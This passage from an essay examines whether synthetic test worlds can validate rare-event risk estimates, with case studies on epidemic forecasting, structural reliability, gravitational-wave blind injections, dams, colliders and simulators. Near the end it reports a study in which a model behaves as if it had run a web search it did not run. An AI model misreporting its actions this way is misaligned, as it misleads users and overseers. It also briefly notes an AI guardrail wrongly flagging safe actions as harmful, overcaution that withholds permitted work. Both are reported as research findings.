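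Neural methods can fail less predictably. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (Kelly, Frazier and Warne, 2026) gives two reasons why their results can be unreliable. The network has to extrapolate when the real data look unlike anything in training, and some parameter settings produce extreme simulations that make it harder for the network to learn about the data of interest. *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which even a moderate mismatch harmed accuracy and calibration.

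*A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) gives the example of a coastal flooding simulator that is calibrated on past storms and may represent extreme winds poorly. Given data from a Category 5 storm, the inference network can confidently return parameters that underestimate the peak surge, with no sign that anything is wrong. The review adds that one popular type of network is especially vulnerable because its training objective amplifies errors in regions of low probability.

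Several remedies exist, each with its own assumptions. Kelly and colleagues concentrate the training on simulations that resemble the observed data. *Robust Amortized Simulation-Based Inference via Learned Error Models* trains a model of the difference between simulated and real data, and assumes that this difference does not change what the parameters mean. That assumption would fit poorly if a frost linked two supposedly independent faults. *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) reports a test on 100 real radio measurements, using a simulator already known to be wrong. A further round of sampling markedly improved the predictions, but the test compared the average predicted signal with the average observed one, so it did not measure accuracy in the tails. According to the review, no method fully solves the problem when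 the simulator's structure is wrong.

### Unfamiliar mechanisms and held-back worlds

The most direct way to avoid the inverse crime is to give the test world a mechanism that the learner's hypothesis class lacks. The earlier tests with a missing game rule and with weather models trained without strong storms did this, and both revealed failures that did not show up in ordinary scores. But the size of the failure depends on the mismatch the tester chooses. In Wirgin's example, doubling the coefficient of the squared term doubles the error of the method that omits it. A tester can therefore make almost any method look bad by choosing a large enough mismatch. A fairer test would also score a learner that has the right mechanism and the same data, to show how much of the error comes from the missing mechanism and how much from sparse data.

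This remedy also works only for a while, because once a benchmark with hidden common causes becomes popular, developers will add common causes to their models. This improves the models if real systems fail this way, but the benchmark will no longer test how a learner performs on an unfamiliar mechanism.

A tester can slow this down by holding back some families of worlds until the methods are final. Otherwise, developers will choose whatever works best on the worlds they can see. If 39 equally good methods differ in score only by chance, the highest-scoring one will look about two standard deviations better than it is. A held-back family corrects this if it differs from the others in ways that matter. Wu and Hilton's held-out input distributions, for example, shared with the others the assumption that tokens are drawn independently.

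A held-back test set can also share a random seed or a sorting rule with the method it tests. *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (2026) tests a system of AI agents on 20 handwritten engineering problems that its developers kept out of training. The reference probabilities for 18 of them come from plain sampling, and those for the two rarest events come from a splitting method. The reference calculations and the tests use the same random seed, so if the agents choose the same method and settings as the reference calculation, they will reproduce its sampling error and the agreement will overstate their accuracy. Using a different seed would fix this. The paper also categorizes the benchmark problems with the same rule it used to train the agents' planner, so a poor rule would not show up as a planning error.

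### Forecasting invented epidemics

Holding worlds back is more convincing when different people build the worlds and the methods. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes a large example, run in late 2015 by the RAPIDD programme of the US National Institutes of Health. Sixteen academic and government groups formed eight teams, each with its own model. They made forecasts at five points in each of four invented outbreaks, covering 140 targets in total, including weekly cases, the size of the outbreak and the timing of its peak.

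The data came from a simulation of Liberia that modelled individual households. In a companion paper, Ajelli, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe how the organisers also imitated how information had reached forecasters in the real West African epidemic. The organisers added reporting errors and gaps, and issued situation reports that were sometimes imprecise.

For weekly cases, the median error of the individual models was 40%. A weighted average of all eight had an error of 27%, and a simple statistical baseline had an error of 57%. More complex models were not more accurate, and two of the three best had only two parameters. The teams were also overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the truth half of the time did so only 38.6% of the time on average, and between 0% and 82.5% of the time for individual teams.

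Every team did badly on the fourth outbreak, in which control measures failed and cases kept growing. Noise in the reports created a false downturn, which most models treated as a real decline. Their estimates of the peak's timing had a median error of eight weeks, compared with zero for the other outbreaks. This failure was not visible in the weekly scores, because the median error for weekly cases was 24%, as low as in the easiest outbreak.

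People who didn't know what noise the organisers had added refitted the original simulation to its own data, to find out how much of the error was unavoidable. Its error on weekly cases still averaged 24%, and it also missed the continued growth in the fourth outbreak. Much of the teams' error therefore came from the noisy data and the difficulty of fitting any model to them, rather than from the models themselves.

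Although the teams were separate, the forecasters knew which published model would generate the data and received a practice dataset in advance. All four outbreaks came from that one model, so if it left out some way in which real epidemics spread, none of them could show whether the forecasters had left it out too. Each outbreak was also a single run, so the organisers could compare forecasts with what happened but not with the true probability of a rare, very large epidemic. They could have measured that probability by running the simulation many thousands of times from the same starting point.

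### Hidden functions on a server

In 2019, the Dutch research organisation TNO ran the Black-box Reliability Challenge, in which participants estimated the small probability that a structure fails when its loads and strengths vary at random. Structural engineers describe a structure with a performance function, which takes a set of loads and strengths and returns zero or less if the structure fails. The organisers complained that earlier comparisons had let analysts explore the problems in unrealistic ways and had disclosed only the final results. They kept the functions on a server, where participants could submit values and receive outputs but couldn't see the formulas. Only the TNO team knew the problems before the results came out.

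Nine research groups took part. Sixteen of the problems were about single components and 11 were about systems. The winning entry, by Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, was the most accurate and efficient on 24 of the 27 problems. Their method, described in *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021), builds an approximation of the hidden function that takes little compute to run, does a very thorough splitting calculation on the approximation, and uses the server only for points where the approximation leaves it uncertain whether the structure fails.

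The result is strong evidence that the method can calculate failure probabilities for functions its developers have never seen, because they could not have tailored it to the formulas as they might have in an open benchmark. But some problems remain difficult. In the developers' own benchmark of 39 methods on 20 problems, one of the hardest has a failure probability of 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ spread over four separate regions. Importance sampling centred on a single region could not solve it, for the same reason that the engineer's simulation of the six valves failed.

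Small errors in the reported scores can also mean large errors in probability. The organisers reported results as a reliability index, which is the number of standard deviations at which a normal distribution has the same tail probability. For a probability of one in a million, the index is 4.75, and a 5% error in the index makes the estimated probability about three times too high or too low.

The challenge tested only computation error. The server returned the exact value of the true function for any input, including those that would destroy a real bridge, so participants did not have to learn anything from limited records. The problems also had some shared assumptions, since participants in a 2018 workshop had discussed what types of problem the challenge should include. Such discussions can keep a challenge relevant, but they also favour problems that the field already recognises.

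A set of problems can also be used in a blind challenge only once. The organisers published all the functions and reference solutions afterwards, so others can check the results, but developers can also tune new methods to those problems. The benchmark in *Active learning for structural reliability* already takes 11 of its 20 problems from the organisers' public repository. The organisers were looking for volunteers to run the next challenge.

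### A fake signal in real noise

Simulated noise may be too simple in ways that neither the simulation's builder nor the estimator's developer notices. One solution is to add artificial events to real data. Physicists did this while searching for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space-time from events such as the merger of two black holes. Before the LIGO and Virgo detectors had found any, a few members of the two collaborations were allowed to add fake signals without telling their colleagues. They could add none, one or several, and they sealed a record of what they had done in an envelope.

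On 16 September 2010, the detectors picked up what looked like a merger. According to *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011), the secret team had produced it by moving the detectors' mirrors, so the signal passed through the same equipment as a real one. The analysts calculated that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years. They wrote a paper, and the collaborations voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to announce a discovery. According to LIGO, about 400 people were watching in person or by video in March 2011 when the envelope was opened and the signal turned out to be fake.

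The exercise also guarded against wishful thinking. A talk from LIGO (2017) points out that scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize had a reason to doubt any event they found.

The analysts detected the signal but misidentified its source. They thought it came from two black holes in the direction of Canis Major, but the secret team had simulated a black hole and a neutron star in another part of the sky. The team had used old software with an outdated waveform model and the wrong sign for the signal in one detector. These small, accidental mismatches with the analysts' model caused the misidentification, and the analysts recovered the right values once they allowed for them.

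The planted signal also resembled the model behind the successful search. That search looked for the waveforms that theory predicts for mergers, and the secret team had created the signal with an older version of the same theory. A second search looked for bursts of any shape. According to slides by Hayama (2011), it did not report a detection because noise was estimated to produce such an event about once in 3.3 years, more often than the threshold of once in eight years. The exercise showed that the collaborations could find a signal of roughly the expected shape, but it gave less reason to think they would find one whose shape nobody had predicted.

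The planted signal also did not test the figure of once in 7,000 years, which was itself an estimate of a rare-event probability. Hayama's slides show how the burst search estimated its own rate. The analysts shifted the detectors' records relative to one another by 200 different sets of time offsets, which turned 24.9 days of data into about 13 years of artificial noise. Shifting the records removes real signals, but it also removes any disturbance that affects distant detectors at the same moment, just as a boiler model with independent faults leaves out the frost. The analysts looked for such a disturbance and found no plausible one, but a single planted signal could not show whether they had overlooked one.

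Planted events could test probability estimates more directly. A tester could add artificial leaks to a chemical plant's real records at a known rate, with warning signs in the days before some of them, and ask a learner to estimate that rate. The background would have the irregularities of real data. But the tester would still have to decide what causes the leaks and what warning signs precede them, and a learner whose developer had made the same guesses would again have an advantage.

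## What a pass or a failure shows about the real world

One failure can refute a general claim about a method, but no number of passes can prove one. This is true even when a separate team built the worlds, the developer never saw them, the true probabilities are exact, and the tester has removed shared assumptions and accidental clues as far as possible.

### What follows from each result

A developer might claim that a method estimates small probabilities to within a factor of ten in any world, given enough data of a stated kind. A single world in which it misses by a factor of a thousand refutes that claim if the test was fair, meaning that a learner with the right assumptions could have found the answer from the same data. The tester also has to allow for luck. If the developer claims only 95% reliability, one bad run proves little, but a method that reliable would fail three or more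 runs out of ten only about 1% of the time.

A method that fails in a synthetic environment may still work on the real problem if a feature that the real problem lacks caused the failure. For example, an importance sampler that misses the second of two routes to a catastrophe remains usable where there is only one route. But the developer has to identify the feature that caused the failure and give evidence that the real problem doesn't have it.

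A pass supports a narrower claim. Suppose the tester draws 300 worlds at random from a family and the method passes in all of them. By the rule of three, counting each world as a trial, the tester can be 95% confident that the method fails in less than about 1% of the family. If the method had failed in three worlds, the bound would be 2.6%. Both figures assume that the developer finished the method and the tester defined a failure before the worlds were drawn.

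"1% of the family" means 1% of worlds weighted by how often the generator produces them, so a kind of world that it rarely produces counts for little, however common that kind is in reality. If the generator gives one world in 1,000 a hidden common cause, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of these worlds. The method could fail in every one of them and still pass the test. Drawing 300 worlds of each kind would solve this, but only for the kinds that the tester thought to separate.

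The 300 passes give no bound for worlds outside the family. An estimator with a perfect score on random walks could get any score on queues. There may be good reasons to expect similar results on both, but they have to come from knowledge of walks and queues, because the sample contains no queues.

### Two dams with the same record

A better method would not remove this limit. Suppose a learner receives a record of n = 10,000 days, or about 27 years, for one of two dams and does not know which. The first dam collapses only if a flood overtops it, which has a probability of one in a billion per day. The second is identical except for a flaw deep in its foundations, which adds 1/n to the daily probability of collapse and gives no other sign.

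The chance that the flaw never acts in n days is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

When it doesn't act, the second dam's record has the same distribution as the first dam's, so any method must give the same answer for both, or the same spread of answers if it uses random numbers. But the true probabilities are 10⁻⁹ and about 10⁻⁴. An estimate within a factor of ten of one is off by a factor of at least 10,000 for the other, and the best compromise, about 3 × 10⁻⁷, misses both by a factor of about 300.

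An estimate counts as right here if it is within a factor of ten of the truth. If a method is wrong about the first dam with probability a, then when the record shows no sign of the flaw, it gives an answer that is right for the first dam with probability 1 − a. Every such answer is wrong for the second dam. The second dam's record shows no sign of the flaw 37% of the time, so the method is wrong about that dam with probability at least 0.37 × (1 − a). A method that is never wrong about the first dam is therefore wrong about the second at least 37% of the time. This lower bound equals a when a is 27%, so every method is wrong at least 27% of the time on at least one of the dams. If the flaw were ten times rarer, 90% of the second dam's records would show no sign of it, as with the common cause in the chemical plant with three barriers. Every method would then be wrong nearly half the time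 or more on at least one of the dams.

The learner's correct answer depends on how common such flaws are. Suppose a generator gives the flaw to a certain share of its dams. The table shows the posterior mean collapse probability after 10,000 days without a collapse.

| Share of dams with the flaw | Best estimate of the daily risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 27 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 370 in a billion |
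| 1 in 1,000 | 38 in a billion |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

The record is the same in every row and the reasoning is correct, yet the answers differ by a factor of about 26,000. A method scores well in the test if its prior matches the share that the generator's author chose. It can learn that prior by training on solved worlds from the same generator. For real dams the share is unknown, and a clean record from one dam gives very little evidence about it.

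A much longer record would distinguish these two dams, but not two dams with a correspondingly rarer flaw. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove a general limit on estimating the missing mass, which is the total probability of all outcomes that have not yet appeared in a sample. For every estimator of it, there is a single distribution on which the estimator keeps failing at larger and larger sample sizes.

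Mossel and Ohannessian construct a distribution with a first outcome followed by an endless series of pairs, each half as likely as the one before. One member of each pair has three quarters of the pair's probability and the other has one quarter, but the learner doesn't know which is which. Sometimes a sample includes every outcome up to the first member of a pair but none after it. The missing mass is then 40% larger if the second member is the likelier one, but the sample is the same in either case. They assign the probabilities within each pair in whichever way the estimator handles badly.

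The theorem guarantees only small failures, with a relative error of more than one part in 10,000 occurring with a probability of more than one in 10,000, although Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to improve those constants. The result matters because it rules out a method that needs no assumptions. Assumptions about the shape of the distribution can make the problem solvable. The Good–Turing estimator is the fraction of observations whose outcome appears exactly once in the sample, and it learns the missing mass if the probabilities of successive outcomes fall off slowly enough, as in a power law.

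### The chance that the argument is wrong

An engineer who applies a well-tested method to a real dam may end up with a figure such as one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a figure of this kind is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. Then

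P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose the engineer's argument puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that it is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶. This is almost all of the total risk, which is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the engineer's figure.

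A one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. The chance of catastrophe given a flaw is much harder to defend. If it were one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total chance of catastrophe would be only two in a billion, but justifying such a low value requires a separate argument, which can also be flawed.

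Ord and colleagues argue that extra uncertainty is more likely to raise an estimate that is already close to zero than lower it, because nearly every alternative value is higher. They also apply the formula to their own argument. Even if there were a 90% chance that their reasoning was wrong and the engineer's figure should stand, the weighted average of the two answers would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the engineer's figure.

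Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examine an earlier safety case, for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States. Physicists had estimated the probability that its collisions would create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth, and put it below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%. The argument did contain a flaw. It treated the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the outcome if the Earth had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom published a correction in 2005, after the collider had been running for five years and experts had relied on the unsound argument throughout. No harm came of the flaw, because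 the corrected bound was lower than the original.

The same formula applies to the result from 300 test worlds, which is consistent with the method failing in up to 1% of the family. If the catastrophe has a probability of one in 1,000 in the worlds where the method fails, they contribute at most one in 100,000 to the risk. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would take about three million test worlds without a failure, and the real world would still have to belong to the family.

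### The case for transfer

Defenders of test worlds can accept all of this and still say that no other test measures an estimator's error. Nobody can check an estimate of one in a million against a real dam. A developer who refuses to use test worlds has only arguments, and the American collider's safety case shows how those can go wrong.

Tests in simulated worlds also catch plain mistakes, which are common. Ord and colleagues report that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly of rounding and transcription, and that audits of working spreadsheets find errors in around 88% of them. A bug in an estimator's arithmetic will distort its answers wherever anyone uses it, even if the simulated world that exposed it was unrealistic.

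The best argument for synthetic tests applies to methods that are given the model and only have to calculate, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the model is true. The error of plain sampling depends only on the number of runs and the size of the probability. The error of importance sampling depends on how many separate routes lead to the event and how well the tilt covers them. These are properties of the model, which the user can examine. A user can also repeat the test on the real model by choosing more common events, with probabilities around one in 10,000, and comparing the estimator's results with those from plain sampling. Such checks cannot reveal a flaw that the model leaves out, such as one in a dam's foundations.

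Tests of calculation transfer better than tests of learning, but not automatically, because some models are hard to examine. Nobody can list the routes to a rare output in a large neural network, for example. Rankings of samplers don't transfer automatically either. A sampler that beats another across many kinds of model will probably beat it on the next one, unless that model differs in a feature known to reverse the order, such as the rarity of the event.

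Ord and colleagues divide the soundness of an argument in a way that makes the limit of this case clear. An argument needs an adequate background theory (T), an adequate model derived from it (M) and a correct calculation (C), so

P(A) = P(T)·P(M | T)·P(C).

Test worlds mainly raise P(C), the probability that the calculation is correct. If the theory is secure and the model and the calculation each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a flaw is about 2%. Perfect testing of the calculation cuts this to 1%, which is still far too large for us to trust an estimate of one in a billion.

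### The case against transfer

Sceptics object that a generator contains only the mechanisms that someone thought of. In 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield between four and eight megatons. It yielded 15, and the fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory but had left the reactions of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, out of their model. If the designers had written a generator of simulated bombs to test their yield predictions, they would presumably have left these reactions out of it too.

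Safety work can increase the share of risk that a family of synthetic worlds leaves out. Suppose a plant has ten hazards that its engineers know about and one that they don't, each with a yearly probability of one in 10,000. The unknown hazard accounts for about 9% of the risk. If the engineers make each known hazard a hundred times less likely, the total risk falls by 90%, but the unknown hazard then accounts for about 91% of what remains. Worlds built from the known hazards, which would have covered most of the original risk, would cover only about 9% of the remaining risk.

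A generator may produce catastrophes its author never planned, because simple rules can interact in unforeseen ways, and a solver will still compute their probability. This gives worlds with rich rules an advantage over worlds with planted events, since they can include surprising combinations of known parts, such as two safety systems that disable each other. They would not have included the lithium-7 reaction, because it was not among the known parts.

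### Wider families, near misses, physics and caution

Making the family wider may only partly solve the problem of a missing mechanism. In the extreme, the family could include every world that a computer program can describe, like the hypothesis class that LawZero proposes for its Predictor. It would then include the missing mechanism, but might give it very little weight. If the prior halves with each extra bit of program, a mechanism that takes 40 bits to describe starts with a probability of about one in a trillion. A clean record barely changes that, so the mechanism adds almost nothing to the estimate unless there are a great many others like it. A learner trained on a wider family does learn to reserve some probability for surprises, but it learns their rate from the generator, and the real rate may be different.

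Near misses can reveal a dangerous mechanism before it causes a disaster. Suppose that the flaw in the second dam produces cracks on one day in 100, and that one crack in 100 causes a collapse. In 10,000 days there will be about 100 cracks, so the learner can easily tell which dam it has. But the cracks alone don't improve its estimate of the risk. If none of the 100 led to a collapse, the share that do is below about 3%, so the daily risk is below about 1/100 × 3/100, or three in 10,000, which is the same bound the learner would get by counting the 10,000 days without a collapse. Near misses improve the estimate only if the learner knows more about how a crack becomes a collapse, for example from breaking thousands of cracked blocks in a laboratory.

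Nuclear engineers use near misses to estimate how often reactor cores are damaged. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) make this estimate from a record of precursors, which are events that could have developed into something worse. They consider the usual engineering models weak at giving the absolute overall level of risk and recommend complementing them with statistical estimates like theirs.

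Physical laws help by ruling out some worlds altogether, and they can also make an unrelated record useful as evidence. High-energy particles from space have struck the Moon and the stars an enormous number of times, often with far more energy than any collider can produce. If such collisions could destroy a planet, some of these bodies should have disappeared. This argument assumes that cosmic-ray and collider collisions are alike, but they differ in one important way. Debris from a cosmic-ray impact flies off at high speed, while debris from a head-on collision in an accelerator can be slow enough to stay and interact.

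Physical reasoning also fails when the physics is incomplete. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the conduction of heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have included the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend using several independent arguments, and praise a 2008 study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for doing so. The study argues that such black holes would evaporate, that any which did not would be unlikely to lose their electric charge, and that if both points were wrong, old stars would not have lasted as long as they have. If three arguments each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be one in a million, but the probabilities can't be multiplied this way when the arguments share a theory.

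The last reply is to give up on accuracy and ask only for a safe upper bound. A cautious method could report one in 10,000 for both dams and never underestimate the risk of either. This works only if the method assigns the flaw some prior probability, and the same is true of the guardrail that uses the most alarming plausible theory.

The cautious bound also causes false alarms. Suppose one dam in 1,000 has the flaw, and the authorities close every dam whose estimated daily risk exceeds one in a million. They will close all the dams with clean records. Only 37% of the flawed dams have clean records, and 63% of those would collapse in the next 10,000 days. To prevent one collapse, the authorities therefore close about 4,300 dams for 27 years. This could be worthwhile if the dams stood above large cities, but calculating the 4,300 requires knowing the share of flawed dams, which the cautious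 bound was supposed to make unnecessary.

Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem for their guardrail. Some simple theories may fit even unlimited data and still wrongly predict harm from a safe action. The researchers suggest that a mentor could show the system which actions are harmless. That would reduce false alarms for the demonstrated actions, but the system would still depend on its prior for a new action that looks risky.

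### Conditions for transfer

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let f be the share of the family in which the method fails, and u the probability that the real world lies outside the family. Let K be the largest factor by which the generator understates how likely any kind of world is to be the real one. Then

chance that the method fails in the real world ≤ u + K·f.

Since there is only one real world, u and K express someone's degrees of belief. With f = 1%, K = 5 and u = 10%, the bound is u + Kf = 10% + 5% = 15%. Testing a hundred times as many worlds without a failure would reduce the second term from 5% to 0.05%, but the first would stay at 10%.

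Whether 15% is acceptable depends on the decision. It may be good enough for choosing between two samplers, but not for acting on an estimate of one in a million, unless a separate argument shows that the catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the method had failed.

In some real systems u is plainly small. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, whose organisers rely on probabilities below one in a million. A lottery machine has a single mechanism by design, and people can check it by counting how often each ball comes up, which takes hundreds of draws instead of millions. For the same reasons, a simulated lottery is a good guide to a real one. A reactor or a city's traffic is much less like this, and we can learn about u and K there only by comparing predictions with what happens.

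### Simulated and real failure rates

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, split the gap between simulated and real failure rates for self-driving cars into the sampling error of the simulation, the sampling error of the road tests, and the simulator's bias. More data reduces both sampling errors but not the bias.

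One proposal is to certify a simulator if there is 95% confidence that its failure rate is within a set tolerance of the real one. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road, or 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones, or 2.25%. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the confidence is only 83%, so the simulator fails. After improvements, its rate is 2.9% and it passes. The tester then runs 50,000 simulated situations and gets a very precise estimate of the simulator's rate, about 2.8%. The real rate could still differ from that by as much as two percentage points, or more if the simulator was wrongly certified.

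Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this check is weak when failures are rare. If the true failure rate is one in a million and the simulator's is one in a billion, 500 real tests and 500 simulated ones will almost certainly produce no failures, so the two will seem to agree perfectly. Passing the check is therefore only weak evidence for a simulator, although failing it is good evidence against one. They add that a simulated failure that never happens on the road may be tolerable, but a hazard missing from the simulation can be catastrophic.

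Robotics researchers have made many comparisons between simulation and reality for common failures. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), a learned simulator predicted how six robot control programs would do in the same 90 sessions that each had performed in reality. The predicted and actual success rates correlated at 0.983, which is high even for only six points. Other simulators rank programs correctly but get their success rates wrong. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also finds that its simulators made tasks too easy. This supports the defenders' view that rankings carry over to reality better than absolute numbers. But the errors are in the dangerous direction, because a simulator that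 makes tasks too easy underestimates how often failures occur.

In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared seven video simulators with real robot trials and found that following the robot's actions faithfully over a long run mattered more for a simulator's reliability than realistic images. Wu and colleagues warn in their survey of video world models that a simulator tuned on familiar control programs may still misjudge a program that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation.

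Traffic simulators have reproduced real crash statistics after being fitted to them. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) simulated about 15,000 hours of traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and matched the real frequency, types and severity of crashes. The neural network at the core of the simulation had learned almost entirely from normal driving and by itself produced far too many crashes. Yan and colleagues therefore added a component that corrects most dangerous manoeuvres and lets a fraction through, and they adjusted that fraction to fit the real crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) likewise adjusts the rates of human error in its simulation until the mix of crashes matches the record. Agreement that comes from fitting is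 useful for testing cars, but it is not evidence that a simulator can predict a crash rate nobody has measured. Evidence of that would be an accurate forecast for a different roundabout, made before anyone looked at its crash record.

OpenAI has published forecasts closer to that standard. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with one model, cut each off after a user's message, and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in the replies and compared these rates with those in real use after the newer model's release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the procedure after the release. For two earlier models, they compared the rates retrospectively.

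Over 60 pairs of model and misbehaviour, the logarithms of the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Some of this correlation reflects stable differences between common and uncommon kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as the simulation. But the simulation beat that assumption in eight of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by at least half.

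The largest error for GPT-5.4 was an underestimate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculate that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

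Calculator hacking also provides some evidence on whether a simulation can reveal mechanisms nobody imagined. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective analysis showed that an automated search through simulated replies would have found it before release, without anyone listing it in advance. This was possible because the simulation used the real model and real conversations, so it contained mechanisms no one had written into it. However, this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million, and that old conversations may never trigger failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

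Older industries have longer records, which are less encouraging. According to *General Conclusions*, a chapter on nuclear risk, there have been 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one every 1,300 reactor-years. Estimates from engineering models had ranged from one every 10,000 reactor-years to one every 100,000. The observed rate is roughly eight to 76 times those estimates, too large a gap for chance to explain with 11 events. Part of the gap may come from pooling reactors of different ages and designs, since a model describes a particular plant. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission still considers such models an important aid to decisions, and Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) wrote a report for it on the models' purpose now that real accident data exist.

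The Space Shuttle shows a larger gap. When it began flying, according to collectSPACE, managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at one in 100,000 per flight, and engineers put it at about one in 100. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA later recalculated the risk using knowledge gained from 30 years of flights. The recalculated risk was one in nine for each of the first nine flights. All nine returned safely, which had a 35% chance at that level of risk. The later figure is also a model's output, not an observed frequency, but it includes failure modes the program discovered only by flying.

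Records like these would provide better evidence about transfer if investigators noted, for every real failure, whether the simulation had already included its mechanism. They could then apply the Good–Turing estimator to mechanisms. If 50 failures had 12 different mechanisms, and five of those had occurred only once, the chance that the next failure has a new mechanism would be about five in 50, or 10%. Ord and colleagues similarly suggest checking a model of large disasters against smaller, more common ones. Both checks work best if large disasters have the same causes as small ones. A mechanism that produces only catastrophes, like the flaw beneath the second dam, would not appear among the 50 failures.
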